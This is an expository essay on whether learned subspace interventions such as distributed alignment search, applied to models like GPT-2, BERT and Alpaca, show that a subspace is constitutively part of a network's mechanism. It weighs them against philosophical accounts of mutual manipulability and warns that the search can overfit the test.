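# Learned subspace interventions as tests of constitutive relevance, and the risk of overfitting the test

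## Constitutive relevance and how it is tested by patching a network

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained neural network's outputs by finding the internal parts that produce them. Researchers mainly use interventions, in which they change something inside the network while it runs and observe the effect on the output. Early studies mostly replaced whole components. Newer methods, above all distributed alignment search (DAS), use gradient descent, the optimisation method that also trains networks, to find a smaller part of the internal state whose replacement changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers then cite the successful replacement as evidence that the part belongs to the mechanism. To judge this evidence, we need a standard for when something belongs to a mechanism, which philosophers of science have developed, and some knowledge of how to intervene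 on a network.

### Mechanisms and their parts

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The paper's example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons, including one named ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which passes through other neurons to the motor neurons and makes muscles contract. These neurons and muscles are parts of the mechanism for backing up, but many other things inside the worm are not.

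Constitutive relevance separates the two groups. A part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it belongs to the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon. Relevance is always relative to a phenomenon, because mechanisms are for particular things the worm does, not for the worm as such.

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion for deciding whether a candidate such as ALML belongs. He modelled it on what neuroscientists do and called it mutual manipulability. A candidate that lies physically inside the system is constitutively relevant if some change to its activity changes the phenomenon (the bottom-up half) and some change to the phenomenon changes its activity (the top-down half). To test the bottom-up half, an experimenter can silence ALML, touch the worm's head and check whether the worm still reverses, or can inject current into ALML without any touch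 and check whether the worm reverses anyway. To test the top-down half, the experimenter taps the head and records whether ALML fires as the worm backs up.

Craver meant this criterion only as a sufficient condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) notes that he gave examples of relevant parts that fail it. A part is shown to be irrelevant only if both halves of the criterion fail. If only one fails, the criterion doesn't settle whether the part is relevant. Critics have disputed whether anyone can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts, but both sides accept the two kinds of experiment.

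Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers look for mechanisms in this same sense in neural networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, likewise treats a mechanism as the causal chain from input to output, with the network's components as links. The phenomenon is then a piece of input-output behaviour, such as completing a sentence about a landmark with the right city. In the top-down experiment, researchers change the input and record the internal state. In the bottom-up experiment, they overwrite the internal state and read the output. They have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and set every number inside the network exactly.

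### Inside a language model

Much of the evidence on learned subspaces comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, and researchers understand its internal workings unusually well. Like its larger successors, it is a transformer that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one.

For each token the network keeps a list of 768 numbers, a state vector, and updates it through twelve layers. This running state is the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

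new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has twelve attention heads, and each head computes a "query" vector at the current token, compares it with a "key" vector at every token up to that point, and turns the matches into weights. The head then copies information from the tokens with high weights, which is called attending to them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a matrix, the down-projection, to get back to 768. After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens.

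An intervention must therefore specify a site, which is a layer and a token position, or a set of them. Within a site, meaningful variables mostly do not have a neuron, a single entry in the vector, to themselves. Neurons often respond to several unrelated properties of the input, and Williams and colleagues report the usual explanation, called superposition: a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of states, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. A direction is a one-dimensional subspace, specified by a vector v of length one. The value of a state h along it is the projection v·h, a weighted sum over all the neurons. A variable stored this way is spread over many neurons, so inspecting them one at a time may not reveal it.

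### Swapping a state between two inputs

The standard intervention on a network is the interchange intervention, in which the experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some internal state with the value it takes on another input, the source. Most of the literature calls this "activation patching". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names.

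*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on it and stores the state of one chosen component. The experimenter then runs the model on the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome", but overwrites the chosen component with the stored state and lets everything downstream run as usual. If the model now answers "Paris", that suggests the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

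How much a successful patch suggests depends on the site. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer will always produce "Paris", since the logits depend on nothing else, so it reveals nothing about where the model looks up locations. Patching intermediate sites is informative because the outcome is uncertain.

This was whole-state patching, which replaces everything at the site. To replace only the value along a direction v, one moves the base state b along v until its projection equals that of the source state s:

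patched state = b + (v·s − v·b) v

For a network layer with two neurons, let v = (0.6, 0.8), the base state b = (5, 0) and the source state s = (1, 8). The projections on v are 3 for the base and 7 for the source, so the patched state is (5, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.4, 3.2). Its projection on v is now 7, as in the source, and its component at right angles to v is the same as in the base. However, neither neuron has the value it took on either input, and the network may never produce this state by itself.

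One successful swap could be luck, so researchers run many and count how often the network gives the predicted output. The predictions come from a causal model, a small algorithm that specifies which variables the network is supposed to compute and how they combine. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four shapes in two pairs. The right answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and a last step that compares the two variables.

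Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the algorithm answers False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where the second pair is equal. Giving the second-pair variable its source value makes both variables true, and the algorithm's answer switches to True. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, but sets the neurons that supposedly hold this variable to their values from the source. The swap succeeds if the network's answer also switches to True. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts. IIA is 100% in a network whose weights Geiger and colleagues set by hand to carry out the algorithm.

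An IIA below that is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the experimenter draws the shapes at random from three kinds, a pair is equal one time in three, so base and source agree about whether the second pair is equal in five cases out of nine. In those cases the predicted output is the base's own answer, so a patch with no effect would score 56%. IIA also doesn't capture shifts too small to change the winning answer, so Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far a patch moves the difference between two logits.

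### A task with a known circuit

Much of the argument over learned subspaces concerns one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced through GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "After Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to", and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The answer is the same if the first clause says "John and Mary" instead. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that is responsible for most of the model's behaviour on this task. Four of them, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, attend from the last token to the second "John" and add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The larger component of this signal encodes the position of the repeated name in the first clause. The Name Mover heads, in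 layers 9 and 10, use the signal in their queries, so they attend less to that position and more to the other name, which they copy to the output.

The evidence for the position signal comes from interchange interventions in which nothing is learned. On ordinary IOI sentences, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the repeated name by about 3.55 on average. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-Inhibition heads with their output on sentences where the two names had changed places, and the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". This is a demanding prediction because "John" is the wrong answer to both the base and the source, so a patch cannot succeed merely by carrying over the source's answer. When they kept the position and changed only the identity of the repeated name to a random one, the difference fell only to 2.45. The model could still do the task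 after any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but not after all of them were removed together.

The same circuit shows why a patch with little effect is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Mueller regards this as a general weakness of interventions on single components, which tend to miss a cause when another cause would have sufficed. Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger models. In 171 of them, the predicted interaction between two sites was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together than when they patched one at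 a time.

### When the search aims at the test

Those errors make researchers overlook real parts. A learned subspace brings the opposite risk, of mistaking something else for a real part. Wang and colleagues first chose which heads to patch and which sentences to patch from, so patching could have left the output unchanged. DAS starts with the desired output and searches for a subspace that produces it when patched. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to adjust a direction until patching along it made the model behave as if the names were in the same order as in the source sentence. The search relied only on the model's predictions, not on any assumption about how the model computes them.

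Suppose a neuroscientist tried thousands of patterns of current on the worm's neurons and kept whichever one made the worm reverse. This would show that the pattern can cause the reversal, but not that the neurons do anything similar when something touches the worm's head.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, borrow a useful standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have done worse had it been false. The hand-chosen patch on the S-Inhibition heads does fairly well by that standard, since few heads in the model have any large effect on the answer. For a trained direction, the severity of the test depends on how often a search with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers would find a direction that works even in a network that lacks the hypothesized variable.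 If this would happen often, the intervention's success may not test anything except the search.

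## How distributed alignment search trains a subspace

The severity of the test a trained subspace has passed depends on how much the experimenter left open to the search. In its original form, DAS searches only for where the hypothesised variable lies within a state. The experimenter fixes the hypothesis, the pairs of inputs, the site and the number of dimensions beforehand. Each of these choices affects how much evidence a high score provides.

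### Why directions rather than neurons

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to replace a slower procedure, in which researchers guessed which group of neurons held a variable, swapped that group's values between inputs and scored the result. The paper estimates that trying every group of 32 neurons in a 768-neuron state would take about 2 × 10^58 seconds, whereas DAS took 1,105 seconds for one layer.

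Speed was not the only reason, because the right group of neurons may not exist. The paper shows this with a toy network that decides whether two inputs are both true, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network answers True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose we hypothesize that the network stores each input as a separate variable. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the first variable's base value with its source value should change the answer to True. Swapping only the first neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays False. But patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which lies 20° from the first neuron's axis, changes the state to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the answer is True. The network stores the first input separately,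 along a direction between the two neurons' axes.

### The hypothesis and the pairs

The experimenter writes a causal model of the task, chooses one of its intermediate variables to look for in the network, and draws pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the experimenter runs the causal model on the base input with the chosen variable set to the value it takes on the source input. The model's answer is the counterfactual label, which the network should output after the patch.

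*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, uses simple pairs of base and source inputs. For example, the base might be "The author near the senators" and the source "The authors near the senators". The variable is whether the subject is singular or plural, and swapping it changes the label from "is" to "are". Since "are" is also the answer for the source, a patch can succeed by carrying over the answer instead of the grammatical number.

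*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses a harder pair, in which the model must say whether an amount of money lies within a price range. The base input is $1.50 with a range from $2.50 to $7.50, and the source input is $9.50 with a range from $3.50 to $8.50. The right answer to both is "No". The variable is whether the amount exceeds the lower limit, which is false for the base and true for the source. Copying the source's value of this variable into the base changes the causal model's answer to "Yes", because $1.50 is also below the base's upper limit. Copying the source's answer cannot produce this label, as was also the case when Wang and colleagues swapped the two names.

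Varied pairs also narrow the range of directions that pass the test. In the toy network, the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1) differ only in the first input, and a patch along any direction from 14° to 51° gives the predicted answer. If the source is (1, 0), the second input differs too, and the patch must change the first without changing the second. Only directions from 14° to 25° give the predicted answer for both pairs. An experimenter who varies only the target variable therefore accepts many directions that would disturb other variables.

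### The site and the rank

In language models, the usual site is the residual stream after one layer, at one token. Arora and colleagues justify this choice by noting that a feature of the input can reach the output only if, at every layer, some token's state carries it. So if the network uses the feature, every layer should have at least one site where a search can succeed.

Experimenters can't tell from this argument which token to choose, so most try several and report the best result. Arora and colleagues took the best-scoring region of the sentence at each layer and averaged those scores over layers. Wu and colleagues searched seven layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and reported the maximum. Each additional site increases the chance of a high score by luck. If 50 independent sites each had a true IIA of 50%, and the experimenter scored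 each on 100 pairs, the best would reach about 61% through sampling error alone. A result is hard to judge unless the experimenters report how many sites they searched.

The rank is the number of dimensions in the subspace. Arora and colleagues use rank one, a single direction, because their variables have only two values. If networks represent such features linearly, one direction should be enough. Rank one also makes other methods easy to compare, because the same patch can use a direction from any source, such as the difference between the average states for singular and plural subjects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) also train single directions, in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. A higher rank can capture variables with more values, or variables that the network spreads over several dimensions, but it also gives the search more freedom.

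### The patch and the loss

The patch along a single direction extends to a subspace of k dimensions. Let P be a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. With h_b for the base state and h_s for the source state, the interchange intervention on the subspace is

patched state = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Multiplying by Pᵀ measures how far the two states differ along each of the k directions, and multiplying by P turns these measurements back into a change of the whole state. Suppose the base state is (1, 0), the source state is (0, 2) and the only column of P is (0.6, 0.8). The projections are 0.6 and 1.6, so the patch moves the base state by 1.0 along the direction, to (1.6, 0.8). This raises the first neuron from 1 to 1.6, whereas whole-state patching would have lowered it to 0 by producing (0, 2).

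DAS looks for the P that minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss(P) = −Σ log p(counterfactual label after patching with P)

where the sum runs over the training pairs and p is the probability that the patched network gives to the label. A label with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues state the loss more generally, as the cross-entropy between the network's output and the causal model's output, each under its own intervention. The two versions agree when the causal model gives one definite answer.

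Training minimises cross-entropy rather than maximising IIA, the final score, because IIA is based on a count of successes. A tiny change to P usually leaves that count unchanged, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow, whereas cross-entropy changes smoothly. Cross-entropy also continues to fall after the label has become the network's top answer, so training keeps strengthening an effect that already counts as a success under IIA. Some researchers use other losses for this reason.

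### Learning the rotation

In each training step, the program patches a batch of pairs and computes the loss from the outputs. It then backpropagates the loss through the later layers to P and changes P slightly to reduce the loss. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed throughout.

Ordinary gradient steps would soon leave the columns of P no longer orthogonal. Geiger and colleagues therefore learn a rotation Q of the entire state and assign the first k coordinates of the rotated state to the variable. This rotation is the alignment map, an invertible function that represents the hypothesis's variables in separate coordinates. If the search covers several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. After swapping a block, the program rotates the state back and the network continues.

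To keep Q a rotation, the program can write it as the matrix exponential exp(S), where S is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), which optimises rotations for another purpose, explains that every skew-symmetric S gives a valid rotation, so a standard optimiser can change its entries freely. In two dimensions, S has one free entry, the angle of the rotation. Geiger and colleagues want a rotation so that the map cannot also stretch the state, although they note that any invertible and differentiable map, even a non-linear one, would work in principle.

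Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, so the random starting point matters. Geiger et al. and Wu et al. each trained from three starting points and reported the best result. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the best alignment, but it adds another step in which alignments are selected by their score.

The last step is to compute IIA for the trained subspace, preferably on pairs not used in training. The founding paper's main results are IIAs on the training pairs, though it also tracks IIA on unseen pairs during training.

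### How many subspaces the search can choose from

A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair of axes. *ROSETTA* (2026), a paper about aligning different kinds of data, sorts the parameters of a rotation by the subspaces they connect, and the same accounting works for DAS. Of the total, k(k − 1)/2 parameters only turn the chosen subspace within itself, and (d − k)(d − k − 1)/2 only turn the remainder within itself. Neither group affects the patch. Subtracting both leaves

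free parameters = k(d − k)

A single direction in the 768-dimensional state of GPT-2 small therefore has 767 free parameters. A two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional state has 1,020, which Geiger and colleagues approximate as 512 × 2. The number grows with k until the subspace has half as many dimensions as the state, then shrinks. At k = d it is zero, because the patch replaces the whole state and there is nothing left to learn.

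### The first two experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on the task with two pairs of shapes, which they call hierarchical equality. They represented each shape by a random vector and trained a small three-layer network until it performed the task without errors. They then used DAS to search for two variables at once, one for each pair, indicating whether its two shapes were the same.

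In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, IIA was 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. With eight dimensions each, the two subspaces together fill the layer. The brute-force baseline reached 60% at best, but it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons.

They also tried a rival causal model with a single variable, the identity of the first object. This model solves the task too, but its IIA in the first layer stayed between 49% and 52%. This failure matters as much as the 100%, because a search flexible enough to fit every hypothesis would have fitted this one too. Finally, they froze the subspace found for the first pair's equality and trained a second rotation inside it to look for the first object's identity. IIA was again about 50%. They concluded that the network represents the relation itself and doesn't merely store the objects.

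The second experiment used BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. A negation reverses the relation. "People are not playing sitars" does not imply "People are not playing instruments", because they may be playing other instruments. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and another for whether there is a negation.

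DAS searched the state of a special token whose final state BERT uses to classify the sentences. IIA was 100% in layer 9 with 256 dimensions per variable. When the causal model contained only the entailment variable, 64 dimensions were enough to reach 100%.

Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside this subspace, which had appeared to represent entailment, and split off a part that represented the identity of one word, with an IIA of 97–98%. They described the subspace as a "data structure" containing two word identities.

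A subspace that stores the two words rather than their relation can still reach a perfect IIA, because the words determine the relation. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so the output changes as the hypothesis predicts even if the network only computes the relation in a later layer. The 100% IIA showed that the subspace contained enough information to determine whether one word entails the other, but not that the network had already computed the relation at that point.

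The second rotation is also found by a DAS search, and that search is much larger in BERT than in the equality network. Choosing half of an eight-dimensional subspace in the equality network leaves 4 × 4 = 16 free parameters, while choosing half of a 256-dimensional subspace in BERT leaves 128 × 128 = 16,384. Some of the success in BERT could come from the larger search, which makes the contrast between the two networks less clear.

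### Learning the size of the subspace

In the original method, the experimenter must choose the subspace size k. For a state with 1,024 dimensions, testing every k would require training 1,024 separate rotations. Wu and colleagues proposed Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

It assigns each variable a block of neighbouring coordinates in the rotated state, and the ends of the block are trainable numbers. A sharp edge would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so the edges start out blurred. Coordinate i gets a weight

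m_i = sigmoid((i − lower end)/β) × sigmoid((upper end − i)/β)

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β is a "temperature" that sets the amount of blur. The patched value of each coordinate is a mixture, m_i times the source value plus (1 − m_i) times the base value. During training, β falls from 50 to 0.1. If the upper end is at 100, its factor gives coordinate 110 a weight of 0.45 at the start and practically zero at the end. For the final evaluation, the program rounds every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the patch an ordinary interchange intervention on a subspace.

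Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that researchers had trained to follow instructions, and to the price-range task described above. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Variable in the causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount exceeds the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
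| Whether it exceeds the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The causal models that check the limits did much better, with high IIA only around layer 10 at a token just after the amount and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca checks the limits at the earlier token and then copies the results to the last one. For the other two causal models, IIA was above zero at every position. The subspaces for the limits also continued to work when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts.

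The comparison between hypotheses is the most convincing part of the study, since all four were tested with the same method on the same network. The scores need to be read against the baselines, because an IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above a random rotation, while the best model is 0.40 above. The two successful models are compatible, since the one with both limits contains the other's variable.

Oddly, the best IIA exceeds Alpaca's own accuracy, so the patched model follows the algorithm more often than the unpatched model solves the task. Wu and colleagues suggest that interventions sometimes put the model into a better state. Training could also explain this, because the loss falls when the patched model gives the right answer, however the patch produces it.

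The subspaces are also puzzlingly large. In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the state, or roughly 205 to 410 of its 4,096 dimensions. Yet each variable is only true or false, and Arora and colleagues expect a single direction to be enough for such a variable.

Other results suggest that the learned size depends heavily on the method. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) applied Boundless DAS to the indirect object identification task. The subspace for the position of the name took up 14.88% of the state, and the one for the correct name took up 46.87%. The same researchers had used 20 dimensions with ordinary DAS. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used a loss that penalizes size, unlike Wu and colleagues' published objective. It searched Pythia language models for the information that distinguishes frequency bands, and reached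 an IIA of 100% with about 29 dimensions in the smallest model and about 12 in the largest. The tasks and models differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a size learned without a penalty is weak evidence of how many dimensions the network needs for a variable.

A large subspace also gives the search many more free parameters. The following table compares the number of free parameters for one variable with the number of training pairs.

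| Search | State size d | Subspace size k | Free parameters k(d − k) | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of shapes, small network | 16 | 8 | 64 | 640,000 |
| Entailment between words, BERT | 768 | 256 | 131,072 | 10,000 |
| Grammatical tasks, Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 1 | 2,047 | 400 |
| Price range, Alpaca | 4,096 | 205–410 | 0.8–1.5 million | 20,000 |

The training pairs outnumber the parameters only in the equality network. In the other three cases, the search might fit its training pairs without finding anything general, so evidence that it generalizes has to come from the score on new pairs. Arora and colleagues tested on 100 separate pairs, and Wu and colleagues on 1,000.

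### The same kind of patch as a way of training a model

A year after the founding paper, *ReFT* (2024) turned the DAS patch into a fine-tuning method, a way of teaching new behaviour to a model that has already been trained. Its main version, LoReFT, leaves all the model's weights alone and edits a few of its states while it runs. In the notation used above, the two interventions on a state h are

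DAS: h + P(Pᵀh_s − Pᵀh)

LoReFT: h + P(Wh + c − Pᵀh)

DAS and LoReFT both overwrite the part of the state that lies in the subspace P. DAS replaces it with the value that the network computed on a source input. LoReFT uses no source input and replaces it with Wh + c, a linear function of the current state h. LoReFT learns the matrix W and vector c along with P. For text generation, both methods train with cross-entropy on the desired output.

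LoReFT works well as a training method. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, it brought the LLaMA-7B model to an average accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, a standard technique that adjusts weights. Its trainable parameters amounted to 0.031% of the model's size. LoReFT also taught Llama-2 7B to follow instructions. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to an older OpenAI model's 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% after fine-tuning all the weights. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats LoReFT with four dimensions as a competitive baseline for steering language models.

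In a more extreme experiment in the same paper, the edit wrote the same learned number into a single direction, at one layer and one token, for every input. With 4,097 trainable parameters, it made LLaMA-7B recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake. Most of the text must already have been in the model's weights, since the same kind of edit could recover no more than 128 tokens of a random sequence. But the model doesn't normally recite the book after the short code used as the prompt, so the edit installed that response.

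When DAS finds a low-dimensional edit that reliably produces the desired output, that alone is not evidence that the network had been using the edited subspace to produce it. *ReFT* suggests that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways or changing the strength of existing ones.

DAS has less freedom than LoReFT, however, because it can only write values that the network produces on other inputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues explain that a successful interchange intervention implies that the experimenter can control the network, but not the reverse. Steering can act on a part of the state that has the same value on every input. Swapping that part between two inputs changes nothing, so DAS can only succeed with a subspace whose value varies between inputs and tracks the hypothesised variable. But the loss depends only on how the later layers respond to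 the patch, and they may respond to a change along a direction that plays no part in their ordinary computation.

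## What a trained success can show about a mechanism's parts

A researcher who reports a DAS result usually claims not only that the patch works but that the subspace is part of the mechanism. On this claim, when the network runs undisturbed, its input determines the value in the subspace, and that value helps determine the output. This requires that an influence run from the input through the subspace to the output, and that the subspace be the kind of thing that can be a part. Philosophers of science have argued for a decade about how experiments can establish such influences. They have mostly taken parthood for granted because they had neurons and kidneys in mind, but for a learned direction it is the harder question.

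### The objection to intervening on a phenomenon

Craver stated mutual manipulability in terms of ideal interventions, a notion from James Woodward's theory of causation. An intervention on X can show whether X affects Y only if the intervention doesn't also affect Y by another route. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure and also relieves headaches directly, giving it to patients cannot show that lower blood pressure relieves headaches.

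In 2016 and 2017, Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini argued that no top-down experiment can meet this requirement. They assume that a phenomenon cannot change without some change in its parts, so anything that changes how the worm backs up also changes some of its neurons or muscles. The intervention cannot change those parts by way of the phenomenon, because a whole does not cause changes in its own parts. It must therefore affect the phenomenon and the parts by separate routes, as the drug does. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed. Mutual manipulability therefore cannot be satisfied if it requires an ideal intervention on the phenomenon.

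In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini concludes that the objection must be mistaken, because scientists do top-down experiments all the time. He points out that a single push moves both a shopping cart and the groceries inside it. Woodward has proposed a relaxed definition that allows an ideal intervention on X to also change whatever X consists of. In the discussion below Piccinini's post, the philosopher Beate Krickel replied that the relaxed definition cannot identify parts by itself, since an experimenter has to know that something is a part before exempting it.

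### Parts that lie between input and output

Craver and colleagues agree that wholes and parts cannot cause changes in each other, but they deny that the experiments require this. They describe the phenomenon as a process with a start (the tap on the worm's head) and an end (the reversal). A top-down experiment intervenes on the start, which comes before ALML fires and does not contain it. Their revised criterion, matched interlevel experiments, consists of three experimental results and a condition that connects them:

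- When the experimenter starts the process but prevents the part's activity, the end changes or fails to occur.
- When the experimenter stimulates the part, the end occurs.
- When the experimenter starts the process and the end occurs, the part is active too.
- Matching: the activity in the experiments on the part must be of the same kind as the activity in the undisturbed process, and its values must fall in an overlapping range.

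Without the matching condition, the results might concern different activities. Touching the worm with a hair might make a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while the experimenter stimulates it to fire steadily at 80 pulses a second. Both count as "activation", but they may be unrelated. The amount of activation can also differ. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but no amount of brushing will.

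Craver and colleagues argue that the four conditions together are sufficient to show that a part lies causally between the start and the end. They hold that constitutive relevance is just this causal betweenness. But the conditions are not necessary. Removing one kidney may not affect the blood, because the other takes over. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle in place is part of the drive train, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

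Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, reaches a similar result by dividing the phenomenon into stages. Her example is a mouse looking for a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water. Where the experimenter puts the mouse into the pool affects later activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, and that activity affects when the mouse finds the platform. The hippocampus interacts with earlier and later stages of the phenomenon, not with the whole of it. The mouse's stomach normally interacts with neither earlier nor later stages, so it isn't a component. Krickel also requires a component to lie physically inside the system.

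On either account, the original objection has little force against patching experiments. A transformer's input, its state after layer 7 and its output are distinct and come in a fixed order, so an experimenter can change the input without directly setting the state.

### What the revised criterion leaves open

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, accept that the revised criterion avoids impossible interventions. They now object that "causally between" has no clear meaning. If it means only that the part is on some causal path from start to end, the criterion requires more than it needs to, because one experiment on the part and one on the start would be enough, and matching would have no purpose.

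If it means that an influence actually travels from start to end through the part, the criterion asks for too little. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with a candidate part X, a second link W that is on whenever the input is on, and three possible background conditions:

| Background | What happens to X | What the output needs | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On, whatever the input | Both X and W | Preventing X stops the output |
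| B | Does not respond to the input | X | Stimulating X produces the output |
| C | The input turns it on | W | With the input on, X is on and the output occurs |

If the experimenter happens to run each experiment in the background where it succeeds, X passes all of them, with matching values. Yet a change in the input doesn't reach the output through X in any background, because the input doesn't affect X in A or B, and X doesn't affect the output in C. This is a concern for research on language models, because the rest of the prompt is a background condition and it changes from one prompt to the next.

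The bicycle example suggests a looser meaning, in which anything that enables the process also counts as a part. But then gravity would be a part of cycling. The natural way to exclude gravity is to require that parts belong to the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues had dropped that requirement.

Baumgartner and Casini also object that nothing follows when a candidate fails the revised criterion. Craver had used the original criterion to exclude things from a mechanism, such as the changes in blood flow that brain scanners detect, because preventing them does not stop a person from performing the task. A failed DAS search is also inconclusive, since the variable might be at another site or gradient descent might have got stuck. A low IIA is therefore better evidence against a hypothesis when the same search succeeds for a rival hypothesis on the same network.

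Baumgartner and Casini prefer their "No De-Coupling" theory, which uses fat-handedness as the criterion. On this theory, the parts of a phenomenon are members of a minimal set of things inside it such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one of them, however many further causes researchers consider. No finite number of experiments can prove this, so researchers have to keep looking for a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing anything in the set. The theory also requires researchers to know beforehand what lies inside the phenomenon.

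### Both halves in one swap

An interchange intervention combines the two halves of mutual manipulability, with the source run as the top-down half and the patch to the base run as the bottom-up half. The patch both prevents and stimulates. In the "author" and "authors" example, it removes the singular value and installs the plural one.

DAS training scores only the bottom-up half of the test, which is whether changing the subspace changes the output. The top-down half, whether changing the input changes the subspace, enters only through the source state. A patch that changes the answer implies that the two inputs produced different values in the subspace, but not that the value depends only on the hypothesised variable. Researchers can check this without any intervention by recording the value on many inputs. For example, they can see whether singular and plural subjects produce separate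 ranges whatever else the sentences contain.

The swap can also handle the counterexample in the table. Baumgartner and Casini's remedy is to change the input, hold every other route at the value it would have had without the change, and see whether the output still responds. A patch does this if the base and source differ only in the target variable. The subspace then takes the value the changed input would have given it, and everything else stays as it was in the base run. If the inputs differ in other respects too, the value arises in one context and acts in another, which is how X passed. A convincing study also needs varied pairs, to exclude directions that disturb other variables.

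DAS satisfies matching along the learned direction, because it writes only values that the network has produced there on a real input. In the earlier example with two neurons, though, the patch gave the projection its source value but raised the first neuron above its value on either input. The values therefore match if the part is the direction, but not if it is the neuron. The mismatch is like that of the neuron that dies from stimulation no touch could cause. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind. For a learned subspace, the answer depends on whether the direction is a part.

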